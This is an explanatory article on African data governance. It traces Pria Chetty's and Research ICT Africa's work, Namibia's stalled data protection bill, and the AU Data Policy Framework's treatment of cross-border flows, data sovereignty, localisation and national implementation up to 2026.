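# Pria Chetty, Research ICT Africa and African data governance

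## Chetty, Research ICT Africa and African data law before 2021

The AU Data Policy Framework is a non-binding guide for the African Union's 55 member states on how to govern data, including who may collect and use it and on what terms it may leave a country. The Union endorsed it in February 2022. Research ICT Africa (RIA), an African think tank on digital policy, gave technical help with the drafting in 2021, when its founding executive director, Alison Gillwald, still ran it. Pria Chetty, a South African technology lawyer, now runs RIA. Her connection to the framework is through the organisation, which she took charge of more than three years after the endorsement.

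In January 2025 the board named Chetty executive director designate, as Research ICT Africa (2025) announced, and she worked alongside Gillwald for six months until 1 July. Gillwald then gave up all executive functions and stayed on as a distinguished fellow, according to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025). Chetty inherited a mission to speed up "digital equality and data justice in Africa", in the words of Research ICT Africa's *RIA welcomes Pria Chetty as Executive Director Designate*. Data justice means, roughly, fairness in who benefits from the use of data and who bears the harm. On the same page Gillwald remarked that her successor "did not have to be a digital policy guru", though the board chose someone with two decades in the field.

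Chetty spent most of those years in consulting and public advisory work. Her Research ICT Africa staff biography, *Pria Chetty*, lists senior roles at the professional services firm PwC, the consultancy Genesis Analytics, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, and EndCode, under whose name she published the study of Namibia described below. She was also a regional data protection adviser to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and a data protection adviser to the African Union. According to the biography, in those two roles she led efforts to develop model frameworks, laws and policies for African countries and guided national reforms. It gives no dates for either role and names none of the resulting texts. It does not list the framework among her work, though a reader could take "adviser to the African Union" to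 mean that she helped to write it.

### Data protection law on the continent

A data protection law sets rules for anyone who handles information about identifiable people. Cape Verde passed the first one in Africa in 2001, and by early 2021 about 30 African states had followed. Some of these laws were not yet fully in operation. Dube and Singh (2021) collected studies of eight countries in *Privacy and personal data protection in Africa*, written for a civil society coalition on internet rights. Of the eight, only Kenya, South Africa, Togo and Uganda had a comprehensive law. South Africa had passed its act in 2013 but did not expect it to be fully in force until mid-2021. Togo had passed its act in 2019 but had not yet created the regulator the act required. Nigeria had no data protection act, but regulations from its information technology agency were in operation.

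More countries have legislated since. The website of The Gambia's National Assembly lists the *Data Protection and Privacy Bill, 2024* as assented to. We Are Tech Africa reported in *Burundi lawmakers approve data protection framework as digitalisation accelerates* that Burundi's National Assembly unanimously adopted a data protection law in January 2026, with an independent regulator and criminal penalties.

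The regulator that enforces such a law is a public body called the data protection authority. It typically takes complaints, investigates them and can impose fines. Its independence matters because the state itself collects a lot of personal data, and the authority must be able to rule against the state. It also needs adequate funding, which South Africa's regulator lacked when Dube and Singh published their survey.

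Data protection laws also control what happens when personal data crosses a border. The usual rule forbids a transfer unless the receiving country protects personal data well enough, and lawyers call a finding that it does so "adequacy". Namibia's draft bill of September 2020 shows how such a test works. Suppose that a bank in Windhoek wants to keep its customers' records on servers abroad:

- It starts from a prohibition, which lifts only if an appropriate level of protection is guaranteed. The guarantee can come from the receiving country's laws, from a treaty, or from binding safeguards that the recipient has adopted.
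- To judge the level, the bank must look at the nature of the data, the purpose and length of the transfer, the laws in force in the receiving country and the identity of the recipient.
- If the protection falls short, the bank can still rely on an exception, such as the customer's explicit consent or an important public interest that a law provides for.
- It must document its assessment, and the data protection authority can suspend or prohibit the transfer.

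Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the European Commission can find a whole country's data protection adequate. Such rules put pressure on countries outside Europe. Fola Odufuwa, who wrote the Nigerian chapter in Dube and Singh, says Nigeria introduced its 2019 regulations partly for fear of being shut out of business with the European Union. The Namibia Media Trust, a press freedom group, told its own government in 2018 that foreign investment was at stake because European companies have to uphold their clients' data rights when they deal with Namibian firms. Alan Finlay, who introduced the volume, took the country studies as a sign that the GDPR shaped national laws more effectively than Africa's own instruments did.

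The first of the two African instruments relevant here is a model law on data protection that the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, developed in 2010 and adopted in 2013. A model law is a draft that governments can use, change or ignore. It creates no rights for citizens or duties for companies until a parliament enacts some version of it. Namibia signed the model law but had no obligation to use any of it.

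The other is the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, known as the Malabo Convention after the city in Equatorial Guinea where the Union adopted it in June 2014. As a treaty, it is binding, but only on the states that ratify it. Those states must pass a law protecting personal data, punish violations of privacy without blocking the free flow of data, and set up an independent authority. The law must contain six basic principles, including consent, accuracy and confidentiality, and give people the right to see and correct their data and to object to its use.

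Governments were slow to ratify the treaty. Seven years after its adoption, Chetty and Alkalay counted eight of the fifteen ratifications it needed to enter into force. The fifteenth came in 2023, and the treaty took effect that June. It does not bind states that have not ratified it.

### The Namibia study

Namibia had no data protection law, although it had ratified the treaty, signed the model law and accepted outside help with drafting. Chetty and her EndCode colleague Alon Alkalay wrote the chapter on Namibia in Dube and Singh. They worked mainly from documents and added only five anonymous interviews, with a private sector data protection expert, a policy researcher, a government official, an academic and a journalist. One of the chapter's main recommendations rests largely on one interviewee's account.

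The volume is inconsistent on whether Namibia has ratified the Malabo Convention. Finlay writes in the introduction that Togo is the only one of the eight countries to have done so, but the Namibian chapter dates Namibia's ratification to 2019. The chapter is probably right, since it lists the ratifying states, and allAfrica's *Namibia*, a 2025 news report, also treats the country as having ratified.

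Chetty and Alkalay noted that Article 13 of the constitution protects the privacy of homes, correspondence and communications, but that no statute spelled out what this meant for personal data. The ITU had helped the government draft a data protection bill and policy in 2013, and nobody had revised either since.

Namibian courts did little to fill the gap. When a woman sued the government over alleged unlawful arrest and torture, the court confirmed her right to privacy but held that its breach "pales into insignificance as against the goal of achieving justice". In another case, the court required proof that the violator had meant to invade someone's privacy and had known that this was wrong, which is hard to show when a company has merely been careless with a database. A court did uphold privacy in a corruption case, where it excluded bank records because investigators had not followed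 the procedure for obtaining them. There was almost no case law on data protection itself. Article 144 of the constitution makes treaties that bind Namibia part of its domestic law, which ought to have given the Malabo Convention some force in court, but the two authors found it hard to imagine a litigant relying on it.

Namibia began issuing biometric identity cards in 2005, then added biometric voter registration in 2013 and biometric passports in 2018. The Communications Act of 2009 drew criticism for letting the state intercept communications without a warrant, and the parliamentary committee that was supposed to prevent abuse was reportedly not operating. The state also owned both major telecoms operators.

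The government had started again in 2020, with the Council of Europe and the Commonwealth Secretariat, and finished a first draft of a new bill that September. Most of the chapter compares this draft, clause by clause, with other instruments. The draft compared well with the Malabo Convention, though Chetty and Alkalay found two requirements missing: a duty on data holders that in effect lets people take their data elsewhere, and a duty to get the authority's permission before certain kinds of processing. In other places the draft went further than the treaty, for instance by requiring organisations to report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours.

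The bill's section on penalties was a placeholder that listed none. The two authors flagged this several times and asked the government to fill it in. Yet they also concluded that the bill met all five principles of a human rights-based approach (participation, accountability, non-discrimination, empowerment and legality), and their case for accountability cites "the presence of various fines and penalties", which contradicts their own criticism. They were more careful about participation, making their conclusion conditional on the government consulting widely. One interviewee had told them that the consultations, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, were poorly attended.

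The most useful part of the chapter concerns who would enforce the law. The bill proposed a new authority with a five-member board, none of them attached to parliament or government, and with a budget drawn partly from parliament and partly from fees on organisations that hold data. The academic among the interviewees doubted that Namibia could afford it or find the people to run it. One alternative was to extend the mandate of the Communications Regulatory Authority of Namibia (CRAN), and the academic had three objections:

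- CRAN already helped the police to obtain information about telephone users, so it would be protecting people's data while assisting those who wanted access to it.
- After a Supreme Court ruling, CRAN could spend its levies only on regulating communications, so the supposed saving was an illusion.
- The change would concentrate a great deal of regulatory power in one body.

The academic preferred the ombudsman, who already had a human rights mandate and was the only official with power to investigate abuses by the police and the intelligence services. Chetty and Alkalay adopted this as a fallback, writing that Namibia might consider appointing the ombudsman if it could not set up a separate authority. The argument about conflicts of interest is good. The argument about cost is weaker, because an ombudsman would need to hire the same scarce specialists, and the chapter has no cost estimate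 for any of the three arrangements.

They also asked for wide consultation on the text, closer alignment with the regional instruments, and an authority strong enough to test the limits of state surveillance. Above all, they wrote, the law "must be passed, must be operationalised and must be effectively governed".

### What became of the bill

By 2022 the draft had lost its entire part on the rights of data subjects, the people whom the data describes. ALT Advisory, a South African consultancy, found this in a review for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a Namibian think tank, and a coalition on access to information. The government was still putting that version through validation in August 2023, according to IPPR's *Data protection in the age of surveillance part II*. The researcher Frederico Links repeated the complaint two years later in Windhoek Express' *Data protection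 bill returns to parliament*, adding that he had not seen the latest text. He dated the removal to 2020, which looks like a slip, since the September 2020 draft that Chetty and Alkalay examined still included the rights to see one's data, have it corrected and claim compensation, among others. Much of their favourable comparison with the Malabo Convention and the GDPR depended on those clauses.

The bill was also delayed. Chetty and Alkalay thought it might reach parliament in 2021. In August 2025 the information ministry promised to table it the following month, according to The Brief's *Namibia's Data Protection Bill to be tabled in September* (2025). In January 2026 the government was promising to fast-track it (CGTN, 2026). Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* reported that, according to budget papers for 2026/27, the cabinet committee on legislation had approved the bill and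 the justice ministry had it for review. An article on allAfrica noted that in May 2026 Namibia still had no comprehensive data protection law in force and no data protection authority. Most recently, the information minister, Emma Theofelus, told CRAN's new board that the government was finalising the bill, according to ITWeb's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*, published some time after the first quarter of 2026.

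## The African Union Data Policy Framework, 2021–2022

In February 2020 the African Union's Executive Council, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, endorsed a digital strategy for the decade. It also told the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, to have a continental data policy ready for communications ministers in 2021. The strategy called for a single digital market, which depends on data moving between countries with different data laws or none.

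The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) covers personal, industrial and public data, as well as competition, tax, intellectual property and broadband. A few of its 71 pages deal with data crossing borders. They matter because the drafters wanted data to move "as freely as possible" but also wanted states to keep control of it.

### How the text was made

The Commission brought in Research ICT Africa (RIA) in 2021, and the German development agency GIZ paid for RIA's work through a programme called DataCipation. RIA's *African Union Data Policy Framework* describes the job as technical assistance to a task team the Commission had convened. Souhila Amazouz, a senior policy officer at the Commission, coordinated the team. Contributors included the World Bank, the ITU, the European Union, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the network of African data protection authorities.

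RIA also ran the public consultation. It held a meeting on Thursday 29 July 2021 and took submissions until the following Monday afternoon, according to Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa* (2021). Anyone who first heard of the proposals at that meeting had four days, including a weekend, to respond. Experts from member states had further chances to comment at a validation workshop and then at the communications ministers' meeting, held by video conference from 25 to 27 October, according to the African Union's *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC on Communication* (2022).

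That December Gillwald chaired a session on the draft at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The unofficial captions in the forum's *Harmonizing regulation for cross border data flows* (2021) contain errors, but her main points are clear. She said that most earlier frameworks had dealt primarily with data protection, while this one was meant to help build a data economy and spread its benefits more evenly. She added that the task force had been "at pains to point out" that rules on data were moot where people had no internet connection.

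The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its session of 2 and 3 February 2022. The Union published it on 28 July, as Power Law Africa's *African Union publishes the AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) reported.

It is hard to establish how much of the text is RIA's. Vellum described RIA as spearheading the process, but the official acknowledgements thank GIZ and RIA in one sentence for "financial and technical support". They list 27 people, not including Chetty, and identify none as RIA staff. The references provide clearer evidence. The drafters cite "Razzano et al., 2020", a discussion paper that RIA published for southern African parliamentarians with Gillwald as second author, on both the meaning of data sovereignty and the rule that a receiving country must protect data adequately. It is normal for an organisation hired for its expertise to cite its own work, but the citation is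 not independent support for either point.

### Three regimes for data crossing borders

The Data Policy Framework sets out three "stylised" ways for a country to govern personal data that leaves its territory, adapted from work by the economists Ferracane and van der Marel and from the World Bank's *World Development Report*. The table below is a shortened version of the framework's.

| Regime | How it works | Benefits | Costs | Capacities it assumes |
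|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (United States, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC) | Few approvals in advance; firms follow voluntary industry standards | Lightest regulatory burden; suits digital trade and creating value from data; privacy is a consumer right | Standards multiply with no guaranteed minimum; the state needs capacity to monitor firms and hold them to account afterwards; limited individual rights, including a lack of consent | Interoperable systems; people and institutions able to create value from data; strong basic conditions for a digital economy; individuals with the skills to consent |
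| Conditional (the GDPR) | Data moves once the exporter meets safeguards set by regulators or international agreements | Better balance between protection and openness; encourages states to create a data protection authority; clear rules; strong individual rights | Exporters must meet conditions first; compliance burdens and bottlenecks in digital trade | All of the above, plus international cooperation and the geopolitical influence to enforce the conditions |
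| Limited (China, Russia) | Government approves transfers and requires local storage or processing | Serves national security and public control of data | Stringent approval; may bring localisation and mandatory storage | The same again |

Namibia's draft bill, with its test for the bank in Windhoek, belongs to the conditional regime, as do most of the drafters' recommendations on transfers. The drafters never tell governments which regime to choose. They ask each country to weigh its economy and priorities, and note that the regimes vary with the type of data. Labhuram (2022), in *What will cross border transfers on the African continent look like*, took the framework to favour an open regime for non-personal data and a conditional one for personal data. That reading is sensible, though the drafters were less explicit.

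The column on capacities is the weakest part of the table. For the open regime, the drafters list a lack of consent among the costs, yet they assume that people are able to give consent. Elsewhere they doubt that clicking a button beside a long legal text amounts to informed consent, particularly where many people cannot read it. For the limited regime, they repeat the earlier assumptions and don't mention data centres, which a country needs if it requires data to be stored locally. A few pages later, their main practical objection to localisation is that some African countries have too few data centres.

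The conditional regime also requires geopolitical influence, which is a serious obstacle for a small state. The European Union has that influence because companies want its customers. A country with a small market can write the same conditions into law, but foreign companies and governments have less reason to meet them. This may be the best argument for acting as a continent, and it explains why the drafters emphasized common rules so strongly.

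### Rules for transfers and a continental mechanism

The African Union Data Policy Framework says that national data protection laws should contain minimum standards for sending data abroad, and that the data protection authority should work out what those standards are. Reciprocity should be "a central principle", meaning that a state lets data go to countries that will protect it as they expect their own data to be protected. The framework adds that this requires each state to be able to enforce its laws, not just to have matching ones. The authority should have the power to suspend transfers to a country whose protection is inadequate.

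Deciding what counts as adequate is difficult, and each country's authority usually makes that judgement for itself. If all 55 member states assessed one another separately, they would have to make 2,970 findings, and two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same country. The African Union Data Policy Framework therefore asks member states to agree on common criteria. It does not propose any, which left the hardest part of the negotiation for later.

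Countries without a data protection law are another problem because there is nothing to assess. The drafters saw two ways of keeping control in such cases. The sending country can forbid the transfer, or the organisations sending and receiving the data can bind themselves by contract. A contract is more useful to a company with lawyers than to a small trader, and the person whose data it covers is not usually a party to it.

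The African Union Data Policy Framework proposed a "Cross Border Data Flows Mechanism" to sit above national rules, comparable to instruments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The mechanism would take account of differences in technology and law between countries. The framework also proposed a common system for sorting data by sensitivity, and a coordinating body, set up with national data protection authorities, to oversee transfers of personal data within the continent. It suggested giving existing African and regional courts explicit new powers to hear disputes between countries.

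The proposal sets no budget or deadline for the coordinating body and does not say what the body could do if a government ignored it. The body would ensure compliance with existing national laws, which helps little where those laws conflict. In another recommendation, the drafters ask member states to define the rules "rigorously" and to identify who should manage the system, so they knew they had not settled the matter.

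Producing a draft that experts could review took almost four years. In December 2025 the Commission opened a four-day workshop in Addis Ababa on three texts, covering cross-border data flows, data categorisation and sharing, and open data, according to the Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*. The texts then had to go to the Union's policy organs for adoption. In late October 2026 African ministers were still calling for faster action on continental digital commitments, Romero Rams (2026) reported in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales*.

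### Two meanings of data sovereignty

The drafters supported data sovereignty but defined it in two incompatible ways. In section 5.4.1.1, on data control, they define it as the view that a state should protect and control data "generated in or passing through national internet infrastructure", which is the definition from RIA's paper. In section 5.4.5, on cross-border flows, they define it as the legal principle that data is subject to the law of the country where it resides. The glossary has entries for cloud services and e-commerce but not for data sovereignty.

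To illustrate the difference, suppose a hospital in Nairobi creates patient records and its software supplier stores them on a server in Ireland.

- Under the first definition, Kenya should control the records because they originated on its networks. But Ireland has a claim too, since the records pass through Irish infrastructure, and so does every country whose cables carry them on the way. The definition contains no rule for ranking these claims.
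- Under the second, Irish law governs the records, including the GDPR, and Kenyan law governs only a copy that stays in Kenya. If the supplier moves the records to a third country overnight, the governing law changes without anyone in Nairobi having decided anything.

Under the first definition, too many countries can claim sovereignty, and the second can leave out the country whose patients are at risk. The drafters partly concede the second problem, writing that "the modern reality of data movements" challenges the concept.

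The choice of definition affects policy. If records fall under the law of the country where they are stored, a Kenyan health minister who wants Kenyan law to apply has a strong reason to require storage in Kenya. If Kenya's claim depends on where the records originated, the minister can let them leave the country and concentrate on enforcing the claim abroad. The framework's recommendations fit this second approach better, since the drafters ask states to make agreements that let them assert control and give people recourse when someone breaks the rules.

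Data protection law can address part of the problem, because the hospital is in Kenya and Kenyan courts can hold it responsible for where it sends its records. Kenya's 2022 regulations permit transfers of personal data to countries that have ratified the Malabo Convention, as Labhuram noted, although Kenya had not ratified it at the time. Ireland cannot join the convention, which is an African Union treaty, so the hospital would need another legal ground for sending records there. If the Irish server leaked the records, Kenya could penalise the hospital but would depend on Irish authorities to act against a supplier with no presence in Kenya.

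The framework also distinguishes "weak" from "strong" data sovereignty, using terms from a 2014 paper by Polatin-Reuben and Wright. In the weak version, companies lead on data protection and the emphasis is on digital rights, while in the strong version, the state leads and the emphasis is on national security. The distinction does not settle whose law applies to the server in Ireland. A separate guiding principle, also called sovereignty, is to build African countries' capacity to manage their own data. This is probably the most useful of these ideas, because a legal claim over data is of little use to a state that cannot trace the data or enforce a judgment.

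Health records may eventually have more specific rules. In October 2026, member states validated a continental framework on health data, but it still had to go through the Union's policy process, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026).

### The argument over localisation

The African Union Data Policy Framework opposes broad data localisation. It defines the practice in critical terms, as the "artificial erection of legislative barriers to data flows", citing a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Localisation rules were spreading worldwide while the framework was being drafted. Lorrayne Porciuncula, a data policy specialist on Gillwald's panel at the Internet Governance Forum, said that 35 countries had 67 such rules in 2017 and that 62 countries had almost 150 by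 2021.

Security is a common reason for requiring data to be stored in its home country. The African Union Data Policy Framework says that security depends on encryption, firewalls, access controls and the rules behind them, wherever the server is. This is a good answer to the belief that local storage is safe because it is local. But the Framework also says that requiring all data to stay in the country, rather than just a copy, exposes it to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. This does not follow, because if location makes no difference to security, a server in Nairobi is no more exposed than one in Dublin. The claim needs evidence that local facilities are weaker, or that one attack could destroy the only copy, and the Framework offers none. It also does not consider that location can matter because a court can order a company on its territory to hand over data.

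Their argument about capacity is stronger. Localisation could require far more storage than some countries have, though the drafters give no figures. Michuki Mwangi of the Internet Society, an organisation that promotes internet access, told the same panel that he had tested connections from 56 points across Africa that morning. More than half reached a site in South Africa in under about 100 milliseconds, but most took over 200 to reach one in Burkina Faso, which has much less data infrastructure. He added that capacity to Europe tended to cost less than capacity between neighbouring African countries. A law that moved data to a poorly connected country would therefore slow services for many users, at least until someone built better links.

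Cost is a related objection. Requiring a local copy while allowing another abroad avoids some of the risk of keeping all data in one place, but companies then pay to store the same data twice. Foreign platforms can afford this more easily than local start-ups, the firms the framework is supposed to help. The framework also warns that broad limits on transfers make businesses lose foreign customers and become less competitive.

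On human rights, they write only that governments need to evaluate localisation against potential harm, without describing that harm. One risk is that a country's own police and intelligence services can reach data more easily when it is stored at home. In Namibia, with its warrantless interception, local storage could have made surveillance simpler.

There is still a reasonable case for localisation. Amazouz told the Internet Governance Forum session that African countries did not know how others collected the data generated on the continent, where they hosted it or how they exploited it. A government in that position cannot supervise much, and a local storage rule at least gives its regulator facilities to inspect. The rule also guarantees some customers for data centres, which nobody will build without them. Today's shortage of data centres is not a complete objection, since localisation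 is partly meant to end it. The new centres might become competitive, or local firms might go on paying more for a worse service, and the framework contains no estimate either way.

African officials have continued to make this case. At a United Nations conference in Tangier in April 2026, participants called for African data to be stored, processed and governed within the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026). This is a looser demand than storage within each country, and it would let several states share a large data centre, which reduces cost and capacity problems. The framework also recommends regional and continental infrastructure. But if Kenya's records were stored in another African country, Kenya would still depend on that country's law and courts. Regional storage therefore works only with common rules of the kind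 that the drafters left for later.

The framework allows localisation for specified types of data, citing financial data in Nigeria and health data in Australia as existing examples. It advises governments to weigh costs against benefits, assess the risks and consult widely, including with civil society, before imposing such a rule. It also recommends that special rules for a sector fit with the country's general data law, so that they do not trap data in separate systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* similarly describes the text as supporting sovereignty while advising against broad localisation.

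A government that wants to go further can still find support in the Data Policy Framework. It affirms that member states have the right to make data rules that suit their interests, including rules to protect information security and to stop outsiders from unfairly exploiting local markets. It also recommends exploring data infrastructure as a means of control. But it warns that states "may erroneously" describe local storage as sovereignty when it is really protectionism, and its guiding principles include removing legal barriers to data flows except where security, human rights or data protection makes them necessary. A minister defending a storage law and a cloud company opposing it could therefore both quote the framework.

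Overall, the text favours the cloud company, since the drafters attach conditions to localisation that they do not attach to free movement. But those conditions are only advice, and national practice still varied widely three years later. Future of Privacy Forum's *Cross Border Data Flows in Africa* (2025) noted that some member states had strict localisation rules while others promoted open flows. The exception for specified types is also loose, because the drafters set no limit on how broad a type can be. A law that kept every medical or financial record in the country would arguably qualify.

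## Putting the framework into practice, 2022–2026

Because the framework is not binding, its effect depends on whether ministries and regulators want to follow it and have the institutional capacity to do so. For a data protection authority, that capacity means a legal mandate, independence from the ministries and companies it supervises, a budget, trained staff, and the power to investigate and punish. A gap in any one of these can make the others ineffective. Under Namibia's 2020 draft bill, which left the section on penalties blank, a company could have ignored even an independent board with little consequence.

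The framework recommends independent, well-resourced authorities and asks the African Union to help states build them, according to Vellum's *AU Data Governance Policy Framework unveils strategies for intra-continental collaboration and innovation*. The framework does not provide the resources. In December 2022 Aretha Mare of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, told the Internet Governance Forum that data protection authorities lacked the money to enforce their laws, according to the session report (IGF 2022). In AfriSIG's *Guidelines to inclusive, multistakeholder implementation of the African Union Data Policy Framework* (2023), participants at a school that RIA helped to convene described ministries and agencies working at cross purposes, small technology budgets under pressure from debt, and a shortage of specialists, especially in government. They also warned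 that donors' priorities could draw attention away from national ones. Donors have paid for most of the work on the framework since then.

### The implementation plan and the self-assessment tool

After the endorsement, RIA helped the African Union Commission with the technical work on an implementation plan, which was to include a tool for assessing capacity and a checklist for monitoring progress. RIA expected the Union to consider endorsing the plan before the end of 2022. Member states had validated it by 1 December, according to the IGF. In validation, invited officials and experts review a draft and agree on its contents. This does not make the text binding or mean that a government has adopted it.

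At the same session, Stella Alibateese, the director of Uganda's data protection authority, said a country would then have to write the framework's recommendations into its own policy and pass any laws it needs. After that, the lead ministry would bring in the other ministries. The government would next review technical standards, so that different systems can exchange data, and assess infrastructure. It would also have to put these needs into its national development plan, or there would be no budget for them.

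The self-assessment tool, finished in October 2022, is supposed to show a country where it stands. AUDA-NEPAD's *AU DATA POLICY IMPLEMENTATION PLAN* (2024), a web page from the African Union's development agency, lists five areas for countries to examine:

- foundational infrastructure
- the creation of value from data, and data markets
- legitimate and trustworthy data systems
- data standards and the sorting of data into categories
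- data governance

A separate part for continental and regional bodies covers common standards and how well their legal instruments fit together. Users score their systems, resources and processes from 0 to 3, and the totals are meant to show which areas need help first.

AUDA-NEPAD opened the tool as an online survey in March 2024 and closed it a year later. The tool's page shows no results, and the section meant for the full document is empty, so outsiders cannot tell which countries took part or how they scored. It is also unclear whether a country with a good statute but an unfunded regulator would score well, a central question for a test of capacity. Self-scoring is another weakness, because a ministry may have reason to mark itself down to attract donor support or up to look ready.

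### Which countries have used it

European governments planned to support 10 to 15 countries. Digital Watch's *The Digital Town Square Problem* (2023) reports that Martin Wimmer of the German development ministry put the European contribution at €57 million, including €20 million from Germany. *The Gambia Moves Closer to Stronger Data Governance* (2025), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), later gave the total as €60 million from the EU and five member states, for a programme running from January 2023 to 31 July 2026. The money covers national policies, regional work and the promotion of investment in data infrastructure.

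GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa* lists Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, The Gambia, Lesotho, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa as countries that have worked with the programme. Nanfuka (2025), in *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, describes GIZ's support for work in Liberia and Uganda, and EEAS's *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy* (2026) reports its support in Eswatini. That makes at least ten countries, the low end of the planned range, though the support Uganda received in 2025 was a training course for 81 people.

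The Gambia made the most early progress. GIZ commissioned RIA to lead the work, and RIA's researchers interviewed 29 people in government, universities, civil society and business. Two ministries with overlapping responsibilities for data signed a memorandum of understanding so that they could work from one position. In July 2025 more than 70 people met in Banjul for two days and went through the draft line by line. RIA revised it overnight, and the participants checked the changes the next morning.

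*Built with Gambians, for Gambians*, by Research ICT Africa (RIA), calls The Gambia the first country to turn the framework into national policy. That is generous, because the finished text still needed government approval. The EU's announcement, which still contains an editor's query, describes The Gambia as "the first (amongst the first?)" to adopt such a policy. RIA's article also says that RIA drafted the framework "in 2022". That date is a year too late, and RIA's own project page describes a smaller role, technical assistance. Because RIA helped to write the framework, helped to plan its implementation and took the commission to apply it in The Gambia, an outside evaluation would be better evidence of success than RIA's own account.

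Mozambique is the better test of whether the approach can be repeated. GIZ describes the problem there as information being confined to separate ministries. A statistics office that wants hospital records, for example, has to know who may release them, in what form and with what safeguards. From July 2025, the organisers trained officials and others in data governance and held structured meetings to work out the contents of the country's first National Data Governance Policy and Strategy. The draft was meant to make data sharing safer, settle each institution's role and increase the public benefit from data. In December, participants met in Maputo to validate the policy and its implementation strategy.

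Six months is quick for a first national policy, which suggests that a common framework saves time. But GIZ's account ends with the validated draft. It does not give the number of participants or the cost of implementation, or name the body that would make ministries comply. It describes Mozambique as still moving towards its policy.

| Country | Text | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | National Data Policy | Participants validated the draft in July 2025; government approval was to follow |
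| Lesotho | Data Management Policy | Participants validated it in October 2025, three months after a workshop to align it with the framework |
| Mozambique | National Data Governance Policy and Strategy | Participants held the final validation workshop in December 2025 |
| Liberia | Data Governance Policy | Organisers consulted on its contents in November 2025 and expected to finish in early 2026 |
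| Eswatini | National data policy | Stakeholders began a two-day workshop on 29 April 2026 |

Guinea is also preparing a strategy in line with the framework, with help from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, according to the commission's *Guinea lays foundations trusted and inclusive national data governance framework*. There appears to be no official count of countries that have adopted an aligned policy. Three had a validated draft by the end of 2025, but none of these accounts records a government formally adopting one. The true number could be higher, since governments may have acted later or without publicity.

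Rules may be easier to harmonise within regional blocs than across the whole continent. The East African Community was drafting a common data law in 2025, and the Southern African Development Community had begun a regional framework. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, trained East African judges in March and regional legislators in April, then supported training for more than 50 officials from 16 southern African countries in September. The president of the East African Court of Justice, Nestor Kayobera, told Nanfuka that his court might struggle with data cases if it did not know what was happening in the digital world. The training is a modest start on the framework's suggestion that regional courts hear disputes over data.

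### Laws and enforcement

Data protection laws have spread much further than aligned data policies. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted 44 countries with such a law in April 2026, up from about 30 in early 2021. It found working authorities in 37 countries, so at least seven of the 44 have a law but no working authority. Some of its other totals are hard to reconcile. It covers 54 of the African Union's 55 member states and lists seven with no general law, which leaves three of the 54 unaccounted for.

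The framework does not account for all of this growth, since governments were already passing data protection laws before 2022. Such laws are also narrower than the data policy the framework recommends, which covers how ministries share data.

An authority can be operating and still be ineffective. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Osei Keja, a Ghanaian in the audience, said enforcement capacity across the continent was notoriously weak, and Sierra Leone's communications minister, Salima Bah, called this a critical concern. She said small countries sometimes wrote the harshest rules they could because they had no other way to get large technology companies to negotiate. But a weak regulator will find harsh rules no easier to enforce than mild ones. Bah's government was still planning an agency to enforce rules on data, according to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #56 Shaping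 Africa's Digital Future A Forum on Data Governance* (2025).

A year later, GIZ's *From Policy to Practice* acknowledged that policy was still moving faster than the institutions. In June 2026, officials from seven countries, including Lesotho, Liberia and Somalia, spent five days in Nairobi learning how Kenya applies its data protection act and how to respond to data breaches. Such exchanges help with skills, but they don't give a regulator money or independence. A useful measure of enforcement would count complaints resolved, investigations finished and fines collected, rather than the laws and authorities counted in CIPIT's headline figures.

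### Data rules by way of trade

The Commission's work on the cross-border mechanism had reached only a draft by December 2025. Meanwhile, trade negotiators produced the Digital Trade Protocol, which has more legal force and includes a part on data. The protocol belongs to the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an agreement to lower barriers to trade between African countries.

To advise the negotiators, the Commission prepared the African Union's *Guidelines for Integrating Data Provisions in Protocols on Digital Trade* (2023) through a task force like the one behind the framework. GIZ funded the work, and Paul Baker of the consultancy International Economic Consulting provided technical support. The Union's Executive Council endorsed the guidelines in February 2024, the same month heads of state adopted the protocol. Negotiators may have used the text before then, but the endorsement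 came too late to shape the protocol itself and could have helped only with the annexes.

The guidelines also add to the confusion over data sovereignty by giving the Union a third definition, although they are supposed to agree with the framework. They describe it as the view that data should be subject to the law of the country "in which it is generated". By that definition, the Nairobi hospital's records on an Irish server should be subject to Kenyan law, which is a clearer answer than either of the framework's two definitions gives.

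Like the framework, the guidelines rely on the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation for their case against localisation. They cite its finding that making data rules 1% more restrictive can cut a country's trade output by 7% and productivity by 2.9%, and cause "a drop of 1.5% in downstream prices". A 7% loss from a 1% change is hard to believe as stated. The guidelines also list lower prices as a harm, although they would be a benefit, so someone probably wrote "drop" where the finding was a rise.

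The protocol's part on data covers cross-border transfers, personal data protection, the location of computing facilities and data innovation, according to *Unlocking Data*, a summary by the law firm Oraro & Company. Under Article 20, states "shall" allow transfers of data, including personal data, subject to an annex and other conditions. Namibia's draft bill, by contrast, started from a prohibition. A government that wanted to stop a transfer to another member would have to justify doing so under the protocol's conditions.

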